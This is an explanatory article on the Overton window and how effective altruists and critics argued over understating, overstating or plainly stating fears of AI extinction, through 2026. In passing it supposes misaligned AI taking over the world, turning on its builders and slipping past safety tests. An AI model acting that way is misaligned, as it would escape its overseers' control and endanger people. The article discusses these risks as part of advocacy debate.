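# Shifting the Overton window on AI risk: what effective altruists said and how critics responded

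## What is the Overton window, and how would anyone move it on purpose?

The Overton window is the range of ideas and policies that a public treats as acceptable to advocate at a given time. A politician who backs a policy outside the window risks losing office, and a private person who argues for one risks ridicule. The term comes from a think tank in Michigan, which first used the idea to raise money. People now apply it to almost any public argument, including the one over whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

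A danger of that size is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the worry about existential risk from AI has come from people in or near effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, an essay on EA's main forum, Davidmanheim (2026) recalls that for years many people in the movement or near it avoided saying plainly what they feared, because it would sound alarmist, and constantly discussed this strategy among themselves. Since 2023, critics inside and outside EA have called the strategy dishonest, ineffective or both.

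### A cardboard slider in Michigan

Joseph Overton was an engineer at Dow Chemical who began as a volunteer at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a think tank in Midland, Michigan, that promotes free markets and limited government, and later became its senior vice president. In the mid-1990s, prospective donors wondered why they should give to an organisation with no vote in the legislature when they could give to a candidate. Overton replied that elected politicians can pass only what the public will tolerate, and that a think tank can influence the public. To illustrate this, he mocked up a brochure that listed the possible policies on one subject, from the least government intervention to the most, with a cardboard slider that framed the few a politician could enact at the time. His colleagues recall in the Mackinac Center's *Larry Reed and Joe Lehman on the Overton Window and Joe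 Overton* that the brochure proved too expensive to produce.

Overton called his idea the window of political possibilities. His colleagues renamed it the Overton window after he died in a plane crash in 2003, at 43. Laura Marsh wrote in The New Republic in 2016 that he never put it on paper, so what is known of it is second-hand. Most of it comes from Joseph Lehman, Overton's friend and later the Center's president, who built a training talk around the idea for other think tanks.

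Russell (2006), the Center's earliest article on the window for general readers, compares the policies on any issue to a yardstick with an extreme at each end. The window is the short stretch in between that is politically possible. Overton stood the yardstick upright to avoid confusion with left and right (Lehman 2009). The window can slide along the yardstick, and it can also widen or shrink. Nobody knows exactly where its edges are, so politicians have to guess. Those who guess badly are defeated at the next election, which Lehman (2010), in *'The Overton Window'*, calls "Overton's Revenge".

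The idea of the Overton window includes two causal claims. The first is that politicians mostly follow the window. Lehman says that social change leads to political change, which leads to policy, and that a leader only rarely moves the window alone. The second is that persuading the public moves the window. Russell's example is schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s, a politician there could propose small changes to the rules on home schooling, but charter schools were out of the question. By 2006, charter schools were well established, and it had become politically risky to propose restricting home schooling.

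The Center tells this as a story of its own success, and it had donors to convince. Marsh, interviewed for On the Media's 2018 radio programme *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy*, thought it "kind of absurd" to credit Overton alone in a state where rich, active campaigners such as Betsy DeVos wanted the same things. Another of the Center's favourite cases fits the model less well. When the Center opened in 1987, hardly anyone could imagine Michigan passing a right-to-work law, which bars employers and unions from making workers support a union. The state later passed one, but a new legislature repealed it in 2023. Lehman says that polls still favoured the law. If he is right, the legislators acted against public opinion instead of following it, and he predicted that voters would punish them at the next election.

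### How a description became a tactic

In 2006 Joshua Treviño, a conservative blogger who worked at a free-market think tank, published a short essay on the window. He listed the steps an idea goes through to become law: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular, policy. That May a writer at the liberal site Daily Kos reprinted much of the essay and advised Democrats to argue for extreme positions and take the abuse, because ideas that used to look radical would then look moderate by comparison. Treviño replied that the writer had understood him "pretty much right".

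A much larger audience learned of the idea in 2010 from *The Overton Window*, a thriller by the broadcaster Glenn Beck. The book sold 329,000 copies in six months, according to Marsh. One of its characters explains that people will accept the middle if you put "a false extreme at both ends". In 2015 the television host Rachel Maddow similarly told her viewers that the way to move the window is to advocate "super-extreme positions".

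*Use your radical fringe to shift the Overton window*, from the activist handbook Beautiful Trouble, compares two ways to move the window. The "long, hard way" is to keep arguing for what you want until the public agrees. The "short, easy way" is to amplify people who demand somewhat more than you want. For example, an American who wants the government to offer a health insurance plan alongside private ones should promote people who want the government to insure everyone, because the smaller plan will then look conservative.

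Lehman says the easy way misreads Overton. He told On the Media that the window is "not a negotiating technique" and compared it to gravity, which explains why a piano falls but is no reason to drop one on somebody. The commentator Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, calls the tactical version a "mutant strain". Overton wanted people to adopt his ideas, so he tried to convince them that the ideas were good. In the mutant version, the extreme idea doesn't have to be good, because nobody plans to carry it out.

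Campaigners can make a large demand for tactical reasons and still want it met. Sean McElwee, who helped to popularise the slogan "abolish ICE" (the US immigration enforcement agency), told the same programme that once abolition became mainstream he would add reparations for detainees, and after that something further left. The interviewer asked whether he was making demands he did not expect to win soon in order to make smaller ones easier to accept. "Exactly," he said, but he gave no sign that he would have minded winning the large ones. Making a demand that one does not expect to win involves pretence only if one would be sorry to see it granted.

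The meaning of the term has widened too. Overton's window covered what a legislator could support and still win re-election. The Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025) gives examples from hardcore music and men's footwear, and elsewhere the Center mentions technology commentators who feel that the window keeps them from raising concerns about AI. Those commentators use the term to mean what anyone can say without being dismissed. In that sense there are many windows, since machine-learning researchers, voters and congressional staff may each dismiss different ideas.

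### Describing the window and planning to move it

The Overton window describes how some ideas are riskier to voice than others, and how those risks change. Hardly anyone disputes this description. Jacobin's *Let's Stop Talking About the "Overton Window"* (2020), which urges socialists to give up the phrase, grants that such shifts happen and asks only why they happen and how much they matter. Some shifts can be measured. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for national health insurance had no Senate co-sponsors in 2013 and 16 in 2017, according to a New York Times article reprinted by Pulse Uganda as *How the politically unthinkable can become mainstream*.

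One example from AI risk is a 2023 US Senate forum on AI, attended by the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research and advocacy group in California. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI causing a catastrophe. MIRI (2024) admits in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that nobody there would have predicted so much interest at the start of 2023.

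It is a much bigger claim that speakers can foresee how particular words will move the window and choose them accordingly. The Mackinac Center's *A Brief Explanation of The Overton Window* attributes most movement to the slow evolution of values, which is "not easily controlled from on high", but the Center also says there that it uses the concept to promote its policies and make Michigan freer. Both can be true if a think tank's influence is real but slow and small compared with everything else. Events can also move the window within weeks. Lehman's example, in The Daily Wire's opinion piece *The Overton Window*, is the COVID-19 pandemic, which made closures and travel bans acceptable almost overnight. Davidmanheim thinks people go wrong when they treat a rough description as a causal model, and doubts that anyone can forecast shifts in the window well enough to guide their actions.

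In the AI dispute, window-shifting means choosing what to say for its expected effect on what will later be acceptable to say. Anyone who does it relies on the bigger claim.

### The organisations in the AI dispute

EA took shape around Oxford in about 2011. Its members at first gave mostly to charities that fight poverty and disease, and the movement later became a major source of money and staff for AI safety. The largest funder associated with it is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has mainly given away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

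Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The company has ties to EA through several of its founders and early investors. In September 2023 it published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company's public commitment to add safeguards, or stop, when its models reach set levels of capability. Supporters hoped such policies would lead to binding rules, while critics feared the policies would replace such rules.

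MIRI is older than any of these. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, believing that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later rejected that belief, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to making such systems safe. For most of the next twenty years it did research and spoke mainly to technical people. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priority, and it now wants an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It does not want the halt to be permanent, because it thinks never building such systems would be a tragedy.

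A halt of this kind is called an AI pause, whether it lasts a few months or indefinitely. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months. Yudkowsky answered in TIME that the world needed an indefinite moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce new models. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands the same year, holds protests and lobbies for a pause by treaty. ControlAI, a campaign group with roots in London, lobbies lawmakers directly to prohibit superintelligence. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, came from Conjecture, a London AI start-up whose co-founder Connor Leahy has also campaigned for a halt.

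### Three ways to talk to a legislator

Suppose a researcher thinks governments should ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task) because she expects it to kill everyone. She has half an hour with a legislator who has never thought about the subject.

A researcher may decide that a legislator would laugh at the word "extinction". So she talks about fraud and bad medical advice from chatbots, and asks for a law that makes AI companies report the results of their safety tests. She saves the ban she wants for a later year, when it will sound less strange. This is called understating, which means saying something weaker than one believes in order to stay acceptable now and say more later. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024), the institute's communications manager describes well-meant advice to MIRI to stay inside the window, "hoard status and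 credibility points" and spend none of them on being weird. The legislator is mistaken about what the researcher thinks until she comes back and says the rest. The plan works only if she does so and if the small law makes the large one easier to accept.

She could instead demand that the government close every data centre and outlaw all machine learning research. She doesn't want this, but she hopes it will make a ban on superintelligence alone look like a sensible middle course. This is overstating, which means demanding more than one wants so that a lesser demand looks moderate. It works only if the legislator compares the two demands. He may instead decide that she is a fanatic, and that other people who worry about AI are too. Social scientists use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's radical wing does to support for its moderate wing.

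A demand is an overstatement if it goes beyond what the speaker wants, which the wording alone does not show. This researcher says "ban superintelligence" and wants exactly that. A lobbyist who made the same demand would be overstating if they wanted compulsory safety tests and would be dismayed to get a ban.

She can also tell the legislator that she expects superintelligence to kill everyone, explain why, and ask for the ban. This approach, called plain statement, means saying what one believes whether or not it lies inside the window. She may not get another meeting. MIRI has chosen this approach and accepts that people may discount it or stop inviting it for a while. It also says that many people at more pragmatic organisations agree with it in private but water the message down in public, though it names none of them.

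People who say plainly what they believe can still hope to move the window. MIRI regards candour as a good default and a way to bring its ideas into the window, and it writes of wanting to "shatter" the window altogether. People who understate or overstate their beliefs may have the same hope. The three groups differ in how closely their words match their beliefs.

Much ordinary lobbying is harder to classify. The researcher might ask for the reporting law because she thinks it would do some good and could pass this year, while a ban could not. This is second-best advocacy, which means arguing for a policy one thinks achievable while believing that a stronger one would be better. She understates her view if she lets the legislator think that reporting would satisfy her, but not if she tells him she would prefer a ban. MIRI makes a second-best request openly. Alongside its call for a worldwide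 shutdown, it asks governments and AI companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development quickly if they one day decide to.

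## What did senior people in effective altruism say about moving it?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has also publicly supported a policy that was not his first choice. In October 2023 he wrote that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, but that he backed responsible scaling policies because more people could agree on them. He did not present this as a way to shift the Overton window. No named EA leader is known to have publicly declared a plan to shift the window on AI risk by saying less, or more, than they believed. The claim that senior people discussed shifting it rests mainly on the account of David Manheim, who took part in some of the conversations.

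Karnofsky's published writing is stronger evidence than Manheim's account of private conversations because anyone can check it. Manheim's account depends on his memory and fairness, and the people he doesn't name can't easily answer him. Guesses about what people were planning, based only on what they did or left unsaid, are weaker still.

### Karnofsky's advice on spreading messages

In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Karnofsky published *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023) on his blog and the EA Forum, with advice on how to talk about AI. He observed that the subject felt too "weird" for many people to discuss comfortably, and hoped that credible, reasonable discussion could help create "an overall background sense that it's OK to take these ideas seriously". This is the closest any senior EA figure has come to publicly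 announcing an aim of moving the window.

He wanted people to shift the Overton window by explaining the danger in detail. He thought shouting that AI development should be illegal could do more harm than good, if only because people would come to find important ideas annoying. But he also thought it "generally not good enough" to spread whichever version of an idea is easiest to agree with, such as the claim that AI could harm society. He wanted listeners to understand the problem well enough to defend a reasonable position in a long argument, and someone who understates the danger by sticking to safe topics can't give them that understanding.

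Karnofsky advised against stressing how powerful AI might become without also explaining how it could turn on the people who build it. He imagined someone trying to convince a friend that AI will be both very powerful and very dangerous. The friend accepts the first point, which is easier to grasp, but misses the second and rushes to help the right country or company build powerful AI first. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant cases, which he felt he shouldn't describe, and that national security officials worried him most. He was choosing words for their consequences, but this was not window-shifting, because the consequence he feared was a race to build AI.

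Standards for testing whether an AI system is safe barely existed in January 2023, but Karnofsky thought it was not too early to spread the message that companies should have to demonstrate safety before releasing a powerful system. He hoped the first companies to commit would put soft pressure on newer ones, and that governments would eventually write similar principles into regulations and treaties. This can fairly be called window-shifting, because he wanted people to get used to a norm before anyone could enforce it. He was also speaking plainly, since he believed in the norm and said what he hoped it would lead to.

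Six months later Karnofsky discussed the same advice on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*). He now worried less about adding to the hype, because so many people were already excited about AI. He wanted communicators to explain that something like the Terminator films was "actually just pretty real", and that tests could easily miss a dangerous system. Even if he was wrong about how fast the danger might arrive, he wanted people to spread the message so that others would produce better arguments against it and change his mind.

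Robert Wiblin, the host, asked Karnofsky what he would tell a senior White House official who wanted to act at once. Karnofsky's favourite idea was a licence for large training runs. Companies would have to do little to get one at first, but the government could later require safety tests. He also liked export controls, and he did not mention a pause. Earlier, when they discussed how to stop foreign governments from stealing AI models, Wiblin had suggested that the only safe course might be not to train them. Karnofsky answered that this "doesn't seem like much of a plan" unless the whole world agreed to it forever.

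### Karnofsky on a pause

Several people had told Karnofsky that it would help if he said publicly whether he favoured a pause. He answered in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky 2023), posted on the EA Forum on 27 October 2023. He began by saying that he was speaking for himself and not for Open Philanthropy, and disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic, through whom he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He had spent much of the previous few months helping to get responsible scaling policies adopted.

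"If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," he wrote. He put the chance that misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) would end up running the world at between 10% and 90%, if people built sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon and in roughly the current way. The pause he had in mind went far beyond the six months in the Future of Life Institute's letter. It would be global, backed by regulation, and would stop both general improvements in AI capabilities and production of more of the hardware that large training runs need. Developers could take a step forward when the risk of catastrophe was clearly negligible, and would then stop again. He thought this might have to go on for decades.

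Karnofsky was much less sure about campaigning for a pause, because a campaign might win only part of what he wanted. If some countries paused and others didn't, researchers could move to the countries that hadn't. If a ban covered large training runs but not hardware and algorithms, progress might leap ahead once the ban ended. If the rules had enough loopholes, the people who worried most about the risks would drop out of AI development and leave it to those who worried least. He thought a US law against training runs larger than the current ones would probably be good if it was meant to last until scientists could put a limit on the risks. He thought an executive order would be bad if the next administration would probably overturn it. He held both opinions with little confidence.

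Responsible scaling policies appealed to Karnofsky because people who disagreed with him could support them too. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is far off can still agree that a company should stop if its models prove dangerous. He thought it would be extremely valuable to establish that some conditions would justify a pause, since people could revise the conditions later.

That is a plan for changing opinion in stages. It has much in common with understating, but Karnofsky told his readers what he would have preferred and why he was asking for less. He wrote that other supporters of these policies should be equally open, so that nobody would think they considered the policies better than regulation. He thought regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly end up stricter than anything the companies imposed on themselves. The post is therefore second-best advocacy, combined with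 a plain statement of his own preferences.

Karnofsky's interests still affect how much weight to give his post. He recommended the kind of policy that his spouse's company had just adopted over campaigning for a halt that would have stopped the company from building better models. He later joined Anthropic himself. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, introduces him as someone who thinks humanity is handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible. He also thought that a company like Anthropic could try out policies that regulators might later make compulsory, which is close to his 2023 argument.

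The psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised the Overton window in the first reply to Karnofsky's post, which does not mention it. He pointed to surveys that, in his view, showed considerable public support for a strictly enforced global pause. He argued that a pause was inside the public's window even if people in the AI industry thought it extreme. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the public might accept a halt to building ever-larger models. He doubted that it would accept Karnofsky's version, which would eliminate many jobs and could effectively dismantle companies such as Nvidia, though neither he nor Miller had asked voters about that version.

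Miller also had his own strategy, which was to get the public to treat work on human-level AI as morally shameful, so that researchers, funders and suppliers would give it up even without a law. He admitted that this was not "the usual EA style". He was openly proposing to change what society finds acceptable, and he fully believed the message he wanted to spread.

### What forum users said about the widening window

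Less prominent people discussed the Overton window by name. In spring 2023, someone started a thread called *Widening Overton Window* on LessWrong, a discussion site that shares many users with the EA Forum. The opening post listed signs that AI risk was getting wider attention. Yudkowsky had written in TIME, several members of Congress had spoken about the risks of AI, and a Fox News reporter had asked at a White House briefing what the president was doing about the threat to humanity. The thread was for discussing these events and "how best to capitalize on this sudden attention".

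One commenter urged every organisation with political or public relations resources to use them immediately, before someone else gave the public a worse story. Another cared less about the window than about "an opening for real conversation". This commenter recalled that public discussion of COVID-19 was fairly sensible in its first months and then became partisan, and expected the opening on AI to close in the same way. A third feared that the public would lump existential risk together with privacy and AI ethics, then divide into camps for and against AI. A user elsewhere on the site thought it was bad that the window had widened, because frightening news travels further than news of progress in making AI safe.

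The commenters were reacting to a window that had already moved. They talked freely about exploiting a shift in opinion, but the thread does not show that anyone senior in EA had planned one. Those who wanted to use the opening did not suggest saying anything they did not believe.

Later that year a post on the EA Forum warned that the outreach might have been "too successful too soon". Its author guessed that AI capable of causing extinction was more than a decade away, perhaps several. If so, the public could look back in 2028 on a panic about an extinction that hadn't happened, and conclude that the experts had raised a false alarm. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the issue would be embarrassed just as the real danger was approaching. The author did not think raising the alarm had been wrong, but recommended saying clearly that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, and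 staying on good terms with researchers who work on present-day harms, since they might appear to have been right.

One reply argued that AI would keep doing impressive things through the 2030s, so few people would think the warnings of 2023 had been silly. The author called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another reader was less reassured, and expected people enjoying the benefits of AI to say that the "doomers" had slowed down something wonderful. Although the exchange was about shifting the Overton window, the author recommended speaking plainly and being open about uncertainty.

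The subject came up again in July 2026, after a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Leong (2026) wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* that the incident had "blown the Overton Window right open". He asked how best to use this opening and cautioned that the earlier one, after ChatGPT, had not lasted.

People on these forums who say they want to move the window often propose doing so by stating their views plainly. Nate Soares of MIRI calls for this in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. One LessWrong user put a project on hold because it seemed possible to make an AI pause acceptable to discuss, and argued that bold claims work only for speakers who believe them. Sceptics include Trevor Levin, who thinks some people in AI safety policy rely too much on the metaphor of a window.

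### Manheim's testimony

David Manheim, who wrote *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, is head of research and policy at the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. The essay was posted on the EA Forum on 16 April 2026 and also appeared on LessWrong, where a reader asked exactly what he was objecting to. Manheim replied that he had been "in the room, repeatedly" while senior figures in EA discussed moving the window on AI risk, and was not guessing about the movement.

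He was reporting what he had heard himself, more than once. But he gave no names, dates or places, and he did not explain whom he counts as senior. He also did not say which practice the people in the room had in mind. They could have been planning to soften their message, or to state their fears more boldly in the hope that others would follow.

The essay suggests that he meant understating. In it, Davidmanheim recalls that people in EA emphasised near-term harms, spoke in technical terms about "alignment" (making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend), and wanted to win credibility with machine-learning researchers before making stronger claims. Many of them talked about global catastrophes when they meant existential risk, and Manheim admits that he blurred the two too. This admission is some of the best evidence in his account because it is first-hand, specific and unflattering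 to him.

Manheim warns that his essay's account exaggerates how convinced people in EA were. Some were very worried and others much less so, and the split was hard to see even from inside the movement. People who talked about other harms because they thought extinction unlikely were not understating their concerns. Manheim also discloses that a language model filled out the essay from his outline and partial draft, and that he then edited the result heavily, so it would be unwise to rely much on the exact wording of its history.

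Manheim criticizes EA but shares many of its aims. He has written that he wants EA to die as a brand, because he hopes effective giving will become so ordinary that it needs no name. He works on the same risks as the people he describes. None of this gives him an obvious reason to invent the conversations, though he may remember best the ones that fit his argument.

### Can an outsider check it?

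The reader who had questioned Manheim knew EA only from reading about it online. The reader asked whether prominent people in EA would read Manheim's comment and publicly agree that they had done what he described. If not, an outsider could hardly accept "they say they are doing it" as proof. The reader found the comment informative and did not accuse Manheim of lying, but objected that someone with only public information had no way to reach the same conclusion.

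The reader also doubted that anyone could draw the line. Writers on AI risk look for vivid phrases to help people understand, which is strategic in a sense, but nobody objects to it. In a heated dispute, people tend to think their own side is sincere and the other is manipulative. The reader suspected that many accusations of game-playing were really disagreements about AI, and would have preferred to debate those disagreements directly.

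Manheim agreed that there was no bright line. He objected to persuading people of one thing so that their reaction would make another thing acceptable, mainly because people are bad at it. He said he did not need to ask what prominent EAs would say about his comment, because he knew what they "did, in fact, say". He added that the strategy "wasn't exactly a secret, it was a declared intention", and that anyone could see this in older posts on the EA Forum.

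What Manheim heard in private gives him good reason to believe his claim, but the useful part of his answer for everyone else is his mention of older posts, which they can look for. He said Rob Bensinger of MIRI had made a similar complaint about five years before. He also mentioned a complaint from about seven years before on what Manheim called "related issues".

The complaint from five years before is probably Bensinger's *Politics is way too meta* (2021), which is mostly about American political journalism. Bensinger argues that reporters spend too much time on how a policy or scandal will look to voters, and too little on whether the policy is good or the scandal matters. He also thinks that calling an idea politically unfeasible helps make it so, because others notice and grow cautious too. He suggests discussing whether a policy would work in one article and whether it could pass in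 another. He cross-posted the piece to the EA Forum because he thought discussion in EA had the same fault.

If that is the post Manheim meant, it supports only part of what he said. It shows that someone close to EA was complaining in 2021 that the movement paid too much attention to what sounded acceptable. But Bensinger was criticising people for deferring to the Overton window, which they can do without planning to move it. He does not accuse EA leaders of planning to move it on AI risk, and he quotes none of them saying they would. Other critics have pointed to early EA discussions about which causes to mention to newcomers first, but holding back a cause from a new recruit is different from shifting public opinion on AI.

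The "declared intention" therefore remains the weakest part of Manheim's account, although it should have been the easiest to prove. Karnofsky's hope for a "background sense" that the ideas are respectable is a declared intention of a sort, but he also advised against watering the ideas down. Manheim mentions Will MacAskill, one of the founders of EA, only because he worked in the same office as Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose writing brought AI risk to a wider audience. Manheim's comment is no basis for attributing a plan to MacAskill or to leaders he does not name.

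### Other reports of private advice

Another LessWrong user replied to the essay that someone in EA had once advised them not to attend an event with policymakers in the UK, because their views sounded "a little too crazy". Manheim did not think the advice was obviously wrong. He thought an organisation that needs to keep policymakers' goodwill may sometimes do well to avoid some topics. He wrote that Yudkowsky could accept people laughing at his TIME article in the White House briefing room, but that the same article from someone at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, would have been a mistake. Manheim took the user's story as further evidence that people in EA were sensitive to the window, but not as an example of the strategy he was criticising. The adviser may only have wanted the event to go smoothly.

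In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour recalls that before ControlAI began briefing lawmakers, many experts from AI policy organisations and think tanks warned that its subjects were too far outside the Overton window. They said politicians could not hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, and some suggested talking about "current issues" instead. Someone who follows this advice is understating if they plan to raise the rest later. Alfour names none of the experts, and AI policy organisations are a wider group than EA. He also has a stake in the story, which he tells to show that ControlAI was right to ignore the experts.

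Fear of ridicule came up in Washington too. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue published on LessWrong, one speaker had heard second-hand of a person whose congressional office took them less seriously after they raised existential risk. Other staffers had told the speaker, without giving specific evidence, that the subject would be poorly received. The speaker had expected this and gave it little weight. They cared more about whether raising the subject would make people more likely to do good things later, perhaps by improving their beliefs or shifting the window. The speaker saw shifting the window as a possible benefit of speaking up, which is another reason not to assume that everyone who discussed it in private wanted to say less.

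### What silence can show

Some criticism of EA leaders was about their silence. Greg Colbourn, replying to Karnofsky's October post, was surprised at how quiet Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy had been since OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. He found Karnofsky's view of the danger very close to his own, and wondered how far ties to Anthropic explained why Karnofsky favoured responsible scaling policies over an immediate pause.

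The question was reasonable, but a person may keep quiet about a pause for several reasons. They may want to stay respectable so that they can ask for one later, which would be understating their views. They may also be unsure that a real-world pause would do any good, or unwilling to damage a spouse's company. Karnofsky said he kept quiet because he did not know which policy to push for. He had realised that his lack of active advocacy "could be confused with opposition to outcomes I actually support".

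Karnofsky's case shows how unreliable it is to infer someone's views from their silence. Before October 2023, it would have been wrong to conclude from his silence that he opposed a pause in principle. There was also no evidence that his silence was part of a plan to shift the Overton window, and there was none in the post. In April 2026, people in and around EA were still arguing about what Open Philanthropy's staff had really believed.

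Even people who keep quiet may not know why they do. Manheim points out in his essay that "this would be counterproductive" is a respectable excuse for not saying something that could hurt the speaker. Nobody can disprove it, because nobody finds out what would have happened if the speaker had been blunt. He thinks cautious people are the worst judges of whether their caution is cowardice, though he does not think it always is.

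## What was said in the April 2026 dispute over candour?

In April 2026 Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, accused people in EA of playing down their fears about AI to gain influence. The blogger Scott Alexander defended them. The argument began on X and spread to LessWrong, where Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed about what the accused believed. The dispute was public, unlike the conversations Manheim remembers, but the participants were mostly describing other people's beliefs, and they often relied on private knowledge.

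### Bensinger's charge

Bensinger had said that EA's effect on existential risk from AI was only about 55% likely to be positive, and someone asked him why. He posted his answer separately so that it would not be buried in another discussion. Readers of the separate post saw a list of faults without the mildly favourable estimate that had prompted it.

He first discussed EA's role as an early source of money and staff for two of the leading AI companies, then how EAs talk. He thought they were "extremely strategic and game-playing" in how they presented things, instead of simply reporting their impressions. He also thought they appealed to modesty about one's own judgement whenever they wanted to dismiss an unwelcome view.

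Bensinger attributed three attitudes to "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", meaning Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and people in or near Open Philanthropy. One was a refusal to speculate. He wrote that these people expect AI to become vastly superhuman soon but think a good scientist should worry only about dangers that are already visible, and that they expect this restraint to make them look credible.

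Another was a double standard of proof. They ask sceptics to prove that alignment can't be solved, and behave as if everything is under control until someone does. But they ask supporters of an international agreement to prove that governments can cooperate, and until then they feel free to do things that make cooperation harder.

The remaining attitude was that worried people should all play down their fears to avoid looking alarmist, and gather allies and influence to use if an important opportunity came. If somebody said that it had come, those who held this attitude called that risky and immodest.

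A person is understating only if they play down their fears. Someone who refuses to speculate, or who demands more proof from diplomats than from engineers, may be reasoning badly but still saying exactly what they believe.

Bensinger argued that ordinary professionals would have done better than EAs. In a mature engineering discipline, engineers have to show that a design is safe, and they can't defend it by saying that critics can't prove it will kill a lot of people. He suspected that typical scientists in the same position would have been readier to state their concerns, because scientists are often bad at political games, know it, and dislike playing them. Most people react to a frightening technology by wanting to ban it, and Bensinger thought this was plausibly better than EAs' attempts to play "eleven-dimensional chess with the Overton window", a phrase that inspired Davidmanheim's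 essay.

He also worried about how this affects everyone else. He thought people can make sense of a difficult subject if the specialists either blurt out their views or have simple motives, such as making money, but that it is much harder to correct for specialists who stretch the truth for complicated reasons. He wanted them to say more or less everything they thought, or leave the conversation.

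Bensinger's comparison was with people who never had the job. He gave no example of engineers or scientists who faced a similar choice and spoke more plainly, and in his post he quoted none of the people he criticised.

### Alexander's defence

Alexander replied that the charge was untrue. He said that, apart from Sam Bankman-Fried, the EA donor who went to prison for fraud, he had not seen EAs do a lot of lying or equivocating, or be particularly shy about their beliefs. He asked Bensinger whom he meant and which of their statements he objected to, and supplied some statements of his own.

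Alexander said that Karnofsky had put the chance of doom at 50% in a personal blog post. Karnofsky's October 2023 post gave a range of 10% to 90%, the midpoint of which is 50%. Alexander also quoted Karnofsky calling the situation "terrifying" and saying that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause, which agrees with the October post.

Alexander cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". According to Bensinger, Amodei gave this number on stage when an interviewer asked for one. Amodei had also wished for five to ten more years before AI reaches human level. He said companies couldn't slow down while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology. But he said that if the US stopped selling chips to China, he was confident he could work something out with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Alexander also credited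 him for *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay Amodei describes as an attempt to "jolt people awake".

These quotations are good evidence that the two men did not keep their fears secret, but weaker evidence of what either man usually says.

Alexander thought Bensinger had mistaken a disagreement for a lack of candour. In his view, Karnofsky and Amodei did not believe that every strategy except a pause was hopeless, and so had not said it. He granted that Open Philanthropy phrased things carefully in public, but he thought MIRI could have used some of the same care. He said MIRI had introduced DeepMind to its funders and got Sam Altman and Elon Musk interested in AI. He said it had also told Silicon Valley that superintelligence would be immensely powerful and would then destroy the world, and that investors had paid more attention to the power than to the danger. Karnofsky had warned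 about the same misunderstanding in January 2023, though he had mostly worried about governments.

Bensinger called this story a myth that people repeat because it is funny. He did not think MIRI had sped up AI on balance, or that the effect was large if it had. He said the fear of saying something that might bring powerful AI sooner had constrained everything he wrote in his 13 years at MIRI. So MIRI also chooses its words for their consequences, at least when it decides what to leave out. Shlegeris, who defended neither side, considered Alexander's point "quite unfair".

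Alexander also complained about attacks on allies. He thought every plan for surviving AI was unlikely to work, so people should try many at once. He wanted to support the campaign for a pause but felt "like a chump trying to cooperate while you're defecting". He said any help he gave might go towards "knifing other safety advocates" while Altman carried on building human-level AI. He argued that if MIRI had got its way, nobody who cared about safety would have joined the AI companies, and the world would have gained a couple of years but been no better prepared.

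Bensinger asked how criticising Anthropic could sabotage it, and doubted that a safety researcher there would give up because of his posts. He pointed out that *The Adolescence of Technology* opens by attacking what looks like MIRI's position, without naming MIRI, and later dismisses the chance of an agreement with China. He did not see why Amodei's criticism of MIRI should count as cooperation if criticism of Amodei by MIRI's staff counted as defection.

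A commenter on LessWrong compared the quarrel to a bargaining game in which two players each demand a percentage of a pie. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, the pie is destroyed. An even split and a 35 to 65 split are both stable, and no rule determines what each player deserves. Each player can therefore believe that they are cooperating and that the other is not.

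### Shlegeris on who believed what

Shlegeris thought that Bensinger and Alexander were both very confused about who believed what. He said that Bensinger had lumped together Anthropic's leadership and the staff who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy around 2022, although the two groups had different opinions. The Open Philanthropy group included Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith, Lukas Finnveden and Tom Davidson, none of whom still worked there by April 2026.

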